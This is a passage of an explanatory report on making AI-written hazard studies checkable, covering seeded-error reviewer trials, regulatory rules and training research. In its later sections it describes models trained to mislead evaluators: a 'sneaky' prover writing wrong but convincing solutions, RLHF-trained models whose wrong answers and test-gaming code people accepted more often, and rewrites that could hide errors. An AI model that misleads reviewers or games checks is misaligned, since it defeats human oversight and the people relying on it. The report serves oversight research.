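The better order may also depend on how well the reviewer and the AI each find hazards. With the full 40 hours and Siddique's other values, reading the draft first gives a higher score if the reviewer would find less than about 53% of the hazards alone, or if the AI finds more than about 90%. A novice, or anyone with a very capable AI system, might therefore do better to start from the draft. However, that result depends on the odd assumption that reviewers who read the draft first keep all of the AI's real findings, while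 those who search first reject 30% of those they hadn't found themselves. If reviewers accepted real findings equally often and had the same time for their own search in both cases, and the AI didn't see their lists, searching first would never score lower.

For important decisions, it seems sensible to have the reviewer look for problems before reading the AI's draft, and to protect the time for this. Clear output can make it faster to compare the reviewer's list with the draft afterward, but managers can cancel that benefit by shortening the schedule to match. Siddique points out that two FMEA tables can look identical even though an engineer worked through one independently and merely accepted the other from an AI. An outside assessor who sees only the finished table can't tell which happened, so the reviewer should save a dated copy of their own list before opening the draft.

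## Output design as a safety requirement

A safety requirement is a condition that a system must meet for its risk to be acceptable, and engineers word it so that a test can show whether the system meets it. "The relief valve shall pass 10,400 kg of gas an hour" is one for the enlarged ammonia plant. The output design of an AI system covers what its output contains, in what order, with what labels and at what length. The case for making it a safety requirement too has four steps:

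1. The company's risk assessment counts on a reviewer to catch the AI system's errors.
2. The reviewer will catch them only if they can grasp the analysis in the time available.
3. Whether they can grasp it depends partly on the form of the output.
4. The company must therefore specify that form, test it with reviewers, and test it again after changes.

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 analyses contain a dangerous error. If reviewers catch 90% of these errors, 1 gets through. If they catch 30%, 7 get through, even though the AI system is equally accurate. To get back to 1 without improving review, a company would have to improve the AI system until only about 1.4 in 1,000 analyses contained a dangerous error.

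A risk assessment that states only that "a qualified engineer reviews the analysis" depends on an unspecified catch rate, even though that rate can change the risk sevenfold.

### Giving review no credit

A company can avoid the argument by giving review no credit, which means showing that the plant is safe enough even if the reviewer approves everything. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes how engineers could do this for an AI component inside a larger system. They would show that the system stays safe whatever the component outputs, so nothing in the system has to check whether a particular output is right. For instance, conventional software might cap a value, or a mechanical stop might keep a valve from opening too far.

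Adelard expects this to work only where the possible outputs are simple or physically constrained. A random number generator could pass the same test, so engineers would still have to show that the AI is better than a conventional component.

If an AI system can only choose a pump speed between 40% and 60%, engineers can check the whole range, so the plant might be safe whatever speed it chooses. A hazard study can contain any sentence, and its worst fault may be a hazard it leaves out, which limits on the output can't prevent. The plant would be safe for every possible study only if somebody, such as a HAZOP team that never sees the AI's draft, found the hazards independently. The team would save no time, but the company could still use the draft for extra ideas, and the draft's form would affect only convenience. Where a missed hazard could kill people, using an independent team is probably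 the better choice until somebody has measured how many errors reviewers catch in AI drafts.

Software can also check some outputs before anyone uses them. Adelard's examples are modelling an AI-generated design and testing a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the real plant. If the check can identify a good design, it hardly matters that most of the AI's proposals fail. An AI system might propose 50 pipe layouts, a stress program might reject 49, and the engineer would still have one to build. Software can't check whether a hazard study is complete in this way, because nobody has a full list of hazards to compare it with.

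A company can also take a middle course and assume that its reviewers catch half of the dangerous errors. It then has to accept a remaining rate of 5 in 1,000 or find other protection, but it needs much less evidence than a company that claims 90%. The case for testing the output is stronger when a risk assessment relies more on review.

### Errors that reviewers catch without understanding

Some errors can be caught without following the analysis, so the second step doesn't hold for every error. A reviewer can notice a pipe diameter of 3 km, and software can find a valve that is missing from a list. An experienced engineer may also feel that a figure is wrong before knowing why. Adelard calls this "problem detection" and distinguishes it from detecting an actual error and from explaining the error's cause. It recommends that operators challenge a system whenever they feel it necessary, even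 if the investigation then finds no fault.

However, as Adelard points out, a wrong but highly plausible output may show no symptoms. Suppose the AI system misreads the relief valve's capacity as 12,000 kg an hour instead of 9,000. The valve would then appear large enough for the worst case of 10,400, and nothing on the page would look odd. The reviewer would find the mistake only by realizing that the conclusion depends on the capacity and checking it against the datasheet. Errors like this are the most likely to remain after software and experienced reviewers have removed the obvious ones, and the second step holds best for them.

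A reviewer who understands an analysis may also fail to catch its errors, perhaps because they are tired or reluctant to delay a project that their manager wants finished. A requirement should therefore measure whether reviewers catch errors, and treat understanding as a means to that end. The personal tests that Barrett and colleagues propose have a different purpose, which is to check whether one person understands enough for one decision.

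### A two-week design phase that took nearly six

The third step, that the form of the output makes a difference, has some support from interviews by Shah and colleagues with ten requirements engineers who had used AI tools. One participant, from the telecommunications industry, said that a design phase planned for two weeks took nearly six, and blamed the delay on manual validation of the tool's diagrams. Some organizations had added a formal "Tool Output Validation" phase to their project plans. Three of the ten participants had stopped using the tools.

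Much of the work was reconstructing information that the output could have included. Several participants built tables that linked each element of a diagram to the written requirement behind it, mainly to find requirements that the tool had ignored. In a medical device project, a tool assumed a default waiting period before escalating an alert. The engineers could easily have approved or rejected this assumption if the diagram had stated it, but they had to find it themselves. Another team didn't show AI-generated diagrams to outside stakeholders because it couldn't explain them properly.

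Participants considered automatic source tracing the most important feature. They wanted to click on a component and see the sentence that had led the tool to include it, and one expected this to save "days, or even weeks" of work.

Shah and colleagues attribute the delays to the lack of explanations, not to the tools themselves. The interview evidence doesn't clearly separate these causes, because the same diagrams also left out components and misrepresented how systems work. In one power grid project, a tool treated "load balancer" as something that distributes network traffic. A link to the source would have revealed that mistake sooner, but somebody would still have had to redraw the diagram. The paper's general claim that validation took three times longer than planned seems to rest on the one telecommunications project. The participants were recalling past projects, and nobody has yet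 tested whether source tracing would save the time they hope for.

Experiments on human reviewers have also had mixed results. Explanations that people can check sometimes improve their decisions, but fluent ones can make people agree with the AI more often without improving their judgment. A company therefore has good reason to test whether a tidier analysis raises the catch rate rather than assume it does.

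### A sample requirement

"The output shall be clear and understandable" can't fail a test, because it doesn't identify a reader or a task. A requirement for the ammonia plant's hazard studies could instead read:

The reader is a licensed process engineer with at least five years' experience who has not worked on the project. The engineer receives an AI-generated hazard study with up to 30 findings, the plant drawings and the sources the study links to. Working alone for at most eight hours, the engineer shall find the dangerous error that testers have planted in the study and state what is wrong. A trial shall demonstrate with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such engineers succeed. On average, the engineers shall reject no more than 5% of the sound findings.

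Describing the reader prevents a developer from running the study on its own staff, who know how the system works. *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs* (Patel, 2026) shows how much readers' questions can differ. For this thesis, Patel interviewed 26 people, including pedestrians, drivers, legal experts, first responders and AI developers, about a series of crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot disengaged shortly before hitting stationary emergency vehicles. Patel turns their questions into requirements for explanations and concludes that whether an explanation is adequate depends mainly on the reader's situation and how they intend to use it.

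To pass, an engineer has to find an error in the study and describe it, not just suspect that something is wrong. If the error is a missing hazard, the engineer has to name the hazard.

Eight hours for 30 findings allows 16 minutes each. Without the limit of 30, a developer could pass the trial with a short study and then sell a system that produces 120 findings. But the system must not omit real hazards to stay within the limit. If a plant has 120 findings that need a decision, the company should divide them among four reviewers or allow four days.

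The 90% pass mark comes from the risk assessment, in which reviewers must catch that share of dangerous errors to reduce them from 10 in 1,000 analyses to 1. A company with safer plants or a more accurate AI system could set it lower. The limit on false rejections is there because a reviewer could otherwise pass by rejecting every finding. At 5%, the limit works out to one or two of the 30 findings in each study.

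Under this requirement, the developer can use a table, a diagram or plain prose. A company can add a few rules about form that software can check on every analysis. For example, each figure must link to a source, each statement must have an evidence class, and the most severe findings must come first. The company could also require a list of the supplied documents that the AI system didn't use. These rules are easy to enforce, but an analysis could satisfy all of them and still mislead its readers, so the company needs the trial to find out whether the rules work.

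A confidence score beside each finding would be a poor substitute. Adelard warns that such scores are at best approximations and that engineers should not treat them as probabilities or base reliability calculations on them.

### Testing with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that testers place in an analysis to see whether reviewers find it. The testers collect a bank of dangerous errors, preferably from past projects, such as misread capacities, confused units, unjustified assumptions and missing hazards. Independent engineers confirm that each error is dangerous and that a reviewer could find it with the documents provided. Each reviewer receives an analysis containing one error drawn at random from the bank, and the testers score the reviewer's answer against a key they wrote beforehand.

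If 29 engineers take part and all of them succeed, the trial shows with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such engineers would succeed. If the true success rate were exactly 90%, the chance of all 29 succeeding would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, and at any lower rate it would be smaller. By convention, a result rules out any rate that would produce it less than 5% of the time. With 28 engineers the chance is 5.2%, which is slightly too high.

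The same calculation shows how much credit a smaller or larger trial can justify. Here every engineer succeeds, and the AI system makes 10 dangerous errors in 1,000 analyses:

| Engineers in the trial | Catch rate the trial supports with 95% confidence | Dangerous errors left in 1,000 analyses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 74% | 2.6 |
| 29 | 90% | 1.0 |
| 59 | 95% | 0.5 |
| 299 | 99% | 0.1 |

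A company that has tested its output on five people can therefore claim at most that reviewers catch slightly more than half of the errors, however well those five did. Claims of near-perfect review deserve suspicion because the table shows that they require a trial with 299 engineers, which hardly anyone will run.

A larger trial can allow for failures. With 46 engineers, one may fail, and with 61, two may. The testers have to choose the number of engineers in advance, because the 95% figure no longer holds if they keep adding engineers until the result looks good enough.

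A developer should aim well above the pass mark. If 95% of engineers would succeed, the chance that all 29 do is 23%, so a good output design would usually fail the trial. If 99% would succeed, the chance rises to 75%.

The 29 must be different people, because one engineer finding 29 errors shows only that this engineer is good at finding them. The errors should vary too. If everyone receives the misread valve capacity, the trial doesn't test whether people notice missing hazards. Even if the errors vary, when missing hazards make up 5% of the bank and nobody ever finds them, the trial could still pass 23% of the time. Missing hazards should be tested in a separate trial, since the form of the output does little to reveal a hazard that isn't in it.

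People who know they are in a test also look harder for errors. Every study in the trial contains an error, compared with only 1 in 100 in ordinary work. The testers can give each participant some clean studies as well, but each takes eight hours, which limits how many they can add. A company could also seed errors in its everyday work, as airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. The reviewers should know that this happens from time to time. The software must remove the seeded error before anyone can approve the study, so that the error doesn't end up in an approved analysis.

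A successful trial shows that the reviewers, the output and the time allowed are good enough together. It doesn't show that the output design caused the success, because excellent engineers might have done as well with a worse document. To measure the design's effect, the testers would need a second group using the old format. If 60% of engineers found the error with the old format and 90% with the new one, about 32 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The testers can support the safety claim without this comparison, but a company needs it to decide how much to pay for the new format.

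Having a second engineer review each analysis may add less than it seems. If 1 in 100 analyses contains a dangerous error and each engineer independently catches 90% of them, 1 in 10,000 analyses gets through with a dangerous error. But a plausible sentence that misled the first engineer may well mislead the second. If the second catches only half of what the first missed, 5 in 10,000 get through.

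The trial with 29 engineers takes up to 232 working hours, or about $35,000 at $150 an hour. By comparison, the design sessions that Schweidtmann's agents ran for a whole ammonia plant cost $224. Few companies employ 29 process engineers who have never seen the project, so several companies could share a trial, or the vendor could pay for one, as long as the participants resemble the engineers who will use the system.

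### Why ratings are not enough

Showing people an analysis and asking how clear it is would take much less work. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (2026), Nias, Aryal and colleagues tried a careful version of this with 240 language model outputs. The prompts described decisions such as whether an approaching object was a ship, or whether to engage an enemy vessel or retreat. Three to five people rated most outputs from 1 to 5 on six questions, one of which asked how well the output supported understanding by explaining its reasoning, structure or context.

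The raters agreed very little. On Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Nias and colleagues also compared pairs of raters who had at least five outputs in common, using a similar measure called weighted kappa:

| What people rated | Alpha, all raters | Average kappa, pairs of raters |
|---|---|---|
| How clearly the output communicates uncertainty | 0.04 | 0.60 |
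| How plausible and coherent it is | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| How well it supports understanding | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| How clearly it shows its sources and assumptions | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| How well it supports action | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Whether it justifies further questions | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The highest alpha is far below the 0.8 that researchers usually want before they rely on such ratings. Nias and colleagues describe the two columns as showing the same pattern, but uncertainty ranks last in one and second in the other. Neither column is precise, because the raters had few outputs in common and different people rated different ones. Both columns have low figures for supporting understanding, which is what a company would most want to measure.

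Nias and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects real ambiguity in the outputs, not a failure of measurement. They may be right, but a pass mark would still not work. If a company required an average score of 4 out of 5 for supporting understanding, an analysis could pass or fail depending on who rated it. The researchers also say they did not design the questions to set thresholds or rank models.

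The ratings also don't show whether anyone would catch an error. The raters judged how a decision-maker would probably interpret each output and didn't have to identify factual mistakes, so a clearly written but false statement could score well. In a seeded-error trial, by contrast, two testers with the same answer key should nearly always agree on whether an engineer found the mistake.

The study is more useful as a warning that an output can make a good impression without clearly showing its sources and assumptions. Nias and colleagues averaged the scores for plausibility, understanding and action into a measure of "surface quality", and compared it with how clearly each output showed its sources and assumptions. The two were moderately related (a correlation of 0.54), but 35 of the 240 outputs (14.6%) scored high on surface quality and low on sources and assumptions. A company could use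 such ratings to choose which analyses to examine more closely. It could also replace the rating for sources with a count that software and people would agree on, such as the share of figures that have a working link.

### Testing again after a change

A trial's result applies to the output that the engineers saw. If the developer replaces the language model, rewrites its instructions or changes the template, the new analyses may read differently even if they are just as accurate. A new kind of plant or less experienced reviewers can also lower the catch rate, and so can a shorter schedule, even though it doesn't change the output. Siddique would therefore have companies qualify the whole workflow instead of the tool alone.

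A company that updates its AI system every month can't run a trial with 29 engineers each time. Software can check every analysis against the rules about form. After a routine update, the company could run a trial with eight engineers and go back to the full 29 if two or more fail. If the true success rate has fallen from 95% to 50%, two or more will fail about 96% of the time. If it is still 95%, this will happen only 6% of the time, so the company will rarely run a full trial unnecessarily. But the small trial would miss a drop to 80% about half the time. Because it reliably detects only large drops, the company should still run a full trial after replacing the model or at fixed intervals.

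So much testing could discourage companies from improving their systems, because a developer that has passed an expensive trial has a reason to keep its old model even if a newer one would make fewer dangerous errors. If a new model cuts dangerous errors from 10 in 1,000 analyses to 1, the company meets its target even if reviewers catch none of them, and delaying the update for a trial would be a mistake. But the company also needs evidence for the new error rate, and measuring an error that occurs once in 1,000 analyses takes thousands of analyses. A trial with reviewers may cost less than that measurement.

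### What regulators require

Several regulators already have or have proposed rules about whether people can understand and check an AI system's output, but these rules rarely define success in a way a company could measure.

American law treats reviewability as a reason to regulate less. A December 2016 law excluded some software that supports medical decisions from the definition of a medical device, according to the Food and Drug Administration's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition for exclusion, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is that the maker intends the software to let a health care professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation. Software that fails any condition remains a regulated device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026)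 explains.

To meet that condition, the agency recommends that the software or its labeling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. The National Law Review reports that, under the 2026 guidance, the agency will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a professional can review the basis independently.

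The American rule therefore specifies a reader and a task, and takes some account of the time available. However, the condition depends on what the maker intends the software to make possible, and a list of inputs on a label is much weaker evidence than a trial in which doctors find deliberately planted errors. The incentive is also odd, because better explanations can exempt software from regulation as a device even if they also lead some doctors to accept wrong advice.

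Adelard's report comes closest to covering a hazard study, because it lists writing safety cases and other documents important to safety among the possible uses of generative AI in the nuclear industry. The report advises the Office for Nuclear Regulation but is not the regulator's policy. Adelard recommends defining explainability requirements for each system according to who is asking, what they want to know and how much detail they can use. It also recommends that the system keep logs, let users trace a result to its data, and let them correct an output or restore an earlier trusted state.

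Adelard defines explainability partly as giving information that will help an operator "eventually trust the output", but an explanation shouldn't build trust in an output that is wrong. The definition also covers helping people detect and diagnose problems, which a seeded-error trial can measure. Adelard acknowledges that current AI can't meaningfully explain why it produced a certain output. It calls for research to define explainability for nuclear operations and to establish what people need, beyond explanations, to detect an AI system's errors.

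The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, high-risk AI systems must be transparent enough for deployers (the organizations that use them) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The accompanying instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and comprehensible to deployers. The word "comprehensible" applies to the instructions, so a well-written manual could satisfy that requirement even if every analysis the system produced were hard to follow. The output would still have to be interpretable, but the article doesn't specify how to test that.

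The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to interpret its output correctly, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or override it. The article mentions interface tools as one way to make oversight effective, so its scope includes output design. It doesn't set a time limit or a share of errors that these people must catch. For biometric identification, it generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

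Article 14 gives human oversight the role described in the first step of the safety argument. Oversight is meant to reduce risks, particularly those that persist despite the act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists what those requirements cover, including risk management, data governance, accuracy and robustness. If the law depends on people to deal with the remaining risks, it seems reasonable to ask how often they succeed.

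The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit checks and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The duties will apply to most high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterward. A tool that only drafts hazard studies may fall outside both groups because it isn't part of the plant's safety equipment, even though an error in the study could leave the plant without a relief valve it needs.

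The missing test methods could still appear in the technical standards that go with the act. A company that follows a harmonized standard can presume it complies with the corresponding duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only the quality management standard for high-risk systems and were still developing the others. A standard on human oversight could require a seeded-error trial and let each industry set the pass mark.

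The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the act's requirements for high-risk systems. In a 2026 paper, EASA states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and calls for a workable role with training, alerts and the ability to override the system and recover. It wants users to have the information they need to understand the system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, explained at a level that suits the safety and operational context.

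Specialists call explanation for a system's users "operational explainability", as distinct from the explanation developers and certifiers need. A pilot responding to a warning may have a few seconds, while a maintenance engineer deciding whether to replace an engine part may have an afternoon. A requirement for the pilot's display might allow one sentence and call for a test of whether 29 pilots reject a false warning in time. The sample requirement for the ammonia plant would suit the maintenance engineer with only a different reader and error bank and a shorter time limit.

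## Training models to write analyses people can check

A seeded-error trial shows whether people can check an AI system's output, but the developer first has to get a model to write output they can check. Instructions and templates help. The developer can also train the model to do this, usually by reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the result depends on what the grader looks at.

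If the grader looks only at the final answer, "the valve is too small" earns full marks whether the working above it is a clear comparison of two figures or gibberish, so the score does not reward working that a person can follow.

Training a model only to reach the right answer can make its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems, using a program that checked only the final number. The model became much more accurate, but it also began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training much of its text was unintelligible even when the answer was right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on. They struggled most with problems that the model often got wrong, where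 a check matters. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

### A small verifier and a prover with two roles

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy builds on the prover-verifier game, an idea from 2021. The prover is a model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller model that scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The verifier stands in for a human reader who is less capable than the prover. Real models only approximate the ideal, in which the prover always writes correct solutions that the verifier accepts ("completeness") and the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those written to fool it ("soundness").

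The researchers first split the problems, whose answers they knew, into one half for each model. Each round of training then went as follows:

1. The verifier saw right and wrong solutions to the same problem and learned to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover wrote new solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned points for solutions that were right and convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned points for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.
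3. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training material and began the next round with fresh copies of both models.

A trick that fooled the verifier in one round would therefore tend to fail in the next. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and got 75 for the father, with every later step correct. A reader can spot the first error from the arithmetic alone but has to go back to the question to find the second. Likewise, a reader would have to check the source to notice that an engineering analysis had misread a relief valve's capacity.

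The scoring rule put convincing the verifier ahead of being right. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to one problem, and the verifier's scores, minus their average, are 2, 1, −1 and −2. The first solution earns 2 points if it is right, and the second loses 1 if it is wrong. The other two lose 1 point each, right or wrong, because they convinced the verifier less than average. A rule that put correctness first worked less well, possibly because the helpful and sneaky solutions soon looked so different that the verifier could learn to tell them apart by style instead of by errors.

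The size of the verifier mattered too. A verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed both failures.

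### What people could check, and what it cost

In the main human trial, 75 people made 15,983 judgments on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, again with 45 seconds for each solution. They weren't told whether their judgments were correct. They were faster and more accurate with solutions from later training rounds. By the end, they did about as well as they did with solutions from the starting model, which had learned from math written by people. The training therefore let the model improve without making its solutions harder to check, though they were no clearer than at the start.

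OpenAI reports that the method improved accuracy half as much as training for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at 60% with the method and 80% with correctness-only training in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax". Some of it may be avoidable, because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. The comparison is also a little unfair, since the researchers could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but still readable.

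People also found the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to judge, which suggests that errors that fool a small model tend to fool people too. This was a pilot with ten participants who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

The experiment is now dated, and its accuracy figures are not a guide to current models. Later work has extended the idea. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes work by Amit and colleagues (2025) in which a fixed, hand-specified verifier questions the model about each answer during use, not just during training. The same paper warns that a person may misjudge even a prescribed check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers still define legibility inconsistently, and that a text can be coherent at each step yet skip reasoning that only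 a strong model could fill in.

### Training on people's approval

Developers often train models on what people prefer or approve of, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to detect.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it. The evaluators didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

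The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using a grader that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments or one that imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgments for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which are roughly what people check by hand.

| | Reading, judgments of arguments | Reading, chatbot preferences | Programming |
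|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Human judgments that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. In the first reading setup, people ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

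The readers had three minutes per passage. An average passage had about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They could read only about a fifth of it and had to rely on the model's argument for the rest. An engineer with 8 hours for a 30-hour review is in a similar position.

The programmers had a more reliable way to check, but the trained model's incorrect programs often passed anyway. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. Before training, the model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests and often failed the evaluator's first test. If reviewers of hazard studies always check the datasheet figures and seldom check the assumptions, training a model on their approval could produce studies with accurate figures and bad assumptions.

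These results are in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that major bugs may explain much of the effect, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to game. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. A commenter on the forum post *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that Wen defended the setup as realistic, but the commenter was not persuaded.

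The reported bugs concern how the models learned, so they cast doubt on whether ordinary training would produce such misleading text. The percentages also aren't a reliable way to predict what a commercial model will do. But people did accept more wrong answers after reading these models' text, so such text can fool careful readers regardless of how a model comes to write it.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and these models misled people far less often. The programmers became more confident and better calibrated. The readers were often left unsure because, as in the math results, rewarding correct answers hadn't made the explanations clearer. Unsure reviewers avoid approving mistakes, but they also can't approve sound findings.

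### Two rewards that favor different texts

A reward for "the reader felt they understood" pays for a clear, wrong finding as readily as for a clear, right one. A reward for "the reader found the error" doesn't. Take the two rewrites from the discussion of comprehensibility, where reviewers accepted 98% of right findings and 85% of wrong ones with the persuasive version, and 95% and 30% with the other. If 10 of 100 findings are wrong, each rewrite would earn:

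| | Persuasive rewrite | Rewrite that helps people discriminate |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each finding accepted | 96.7 | 88.5 |
| One point for each finding judged correctly | 89.7 | 92.5 |

Training on acceptance would favor the persuasive rewrite. Training on correct judgments would favor the other rewrite only if more than about 5% of the findings are wrong. If only 2 of the 100 findings are wrong, the persuasive rewrite also leads on correct judgments, by 96.3 to 94.5. A developer with an accurate model therefore has to add wrong findings to the training material or give the existing ones more weight. Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

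A developer can't simply reward a model whenever a reader finds one of its errors, because the model could get more reward by making blatant errors. The prover-verifier game rewards the verifier for detecting errors and the sneaky prover for hiding them.

Using engineers' own performance as the reward would be expensive. Wen and colleagues trained their grader for the first reading setup on 8,525 examples. If each judgment took an engineer 15 minutes at $150 an hour, that many would take about 2,130 hours and cost about $320,000. The developer would then train the model against a grader that imitates those engineers, and the model could exploit the grader's mistakes.

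It's much easier to reward features of the text. *Shielded RecRL* (2026) trains a model to explain recommendations to users. It rewards explanations for being close to 40 words long, mentioning relevant keywords, and having complete sentences and proper punctuation, so a false explanation could earn the full reward.

### AI critics

A developer can add a critic, a model that reads the analysis and points the reviewer to possible flaws, instead of changing how the original model writes. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarizes early work by McAleese and colleagues (2024) on critics for code. Their critics caught more bugs than unaided people did, and for naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also invented bugs, though a person and a critic working together invented fewer than the critic alone.

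Recent AI critics can be very thorough. In *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, the most thorough system found 64% of the critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviewers. About 3.6% of the flaws it reported were invented, all of them minor.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) is the closest of these tests to engineering. In it, language models reviewed short pieces of code that describes a chip's circuits. The models rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped more than any other change. The paper recommends using simulation to settle disagreements between models and treating a critic's explanation as a claim that someone has to verify.

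Whether a critic saves time depends on how many correct findings it flags by mistake. Suppose 10 of the reviewer's 120 findings are wrong, and a critic flags 9 of them. If it also flags 20% of the 110 correct ones, the reviewer has 31 findings to judge, which takes just under 8 hours. If it flags half of the correct ones, the reviewer has 64 to judge, which takes 16 hours. In both cases the critic misses one wrong finding, which then looks as if it has passed a check.

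Adding more critics may not help much. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a case in which ten AI reviewers unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw, but a single test showed that the flaw did not exist. Someone reviewing a hazard study may likewise learn more from checking a valve's datasheet than from collecting ten opinions that agree.

### Rewriting a finished analysis

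One way to avoid the legibility tax is to have one model work out the answer without having to make its working legible, and another explain it. Kirchner and colleagues proposed this in 2024, partly because they feared that training a model to make its working look good could encourage it to hide its intentions. Kim and Lee tried it, again on grade-school math. They trained a "solver" only to be right, then trained a "translator" to rewrite the solver's solution so that a smaller verifier could check it, without changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator argued for wrong answers, as in the original game.

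The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A model trained with a version of the ordinary prover-verifier game got only 22.3%, although Kim and Lee note that it could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. The models were small and old, so the comparison matters more than the scores. The translations became shorter and more structured, but nobody tested whether people could check them more easily.

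The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. At that rate, a study with 120 findings would have a 21% chance of containing at least one changed conclusion. In this experiment, "faithful" also means only that the final answer is the same. A translator could shorten "the valve passes 9,000 kg an hour if the discharge pipe is clear" by dropping the condition. The conclusion that the valve is too small would remain, but the reviewer would no longer know to ask about the pipe. A translator could also replace the solver's bad reasoning with a better argument for the same answer, removing the clue that would have exposed a mistake.

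Software can compare the figures in the original and the translator's rewrite, and the reviewer should be able to open the original at any point. Anyone who tests such a system by planting errors should put them in the original, before the translator rewrites it, to find out whether the rewriting hides them.

### From school mathematics to hazard studies

None of these experiments used a hazard study or an FMEA. Both prover-verifier experiments used school mathematics, and the experiment on approval used reading and programming. The critics reviewed code, scientific papers and chip designs of at most 134 lines. None of the experiments trained a model on how well engineers found errors.

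The main obstacle is that a hazard study as a whole often has no single right answer, whereas Kirchner and colleagues knew the right answer to every problem they used. Some parts of a hazard study do have right answers, such as a valve's capacity or the pressure in a vessel. A developer could train a model to explain those parts clearly and hope that it explains severity ratings just as clearly. Kirchner and colleagues expect that training on varied subjects could carry over to subjects without known answers, but they used only one dataset and didn't test this.

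Developers could also create training data with known errors by planting them in studies that engineers have already checked. The chip-design experiment is a reason for caution, because testing with artificial defects overstated how well the AI reviewers found real ones. Real errors from past projects would be better training material, but companies would have to record and share them.
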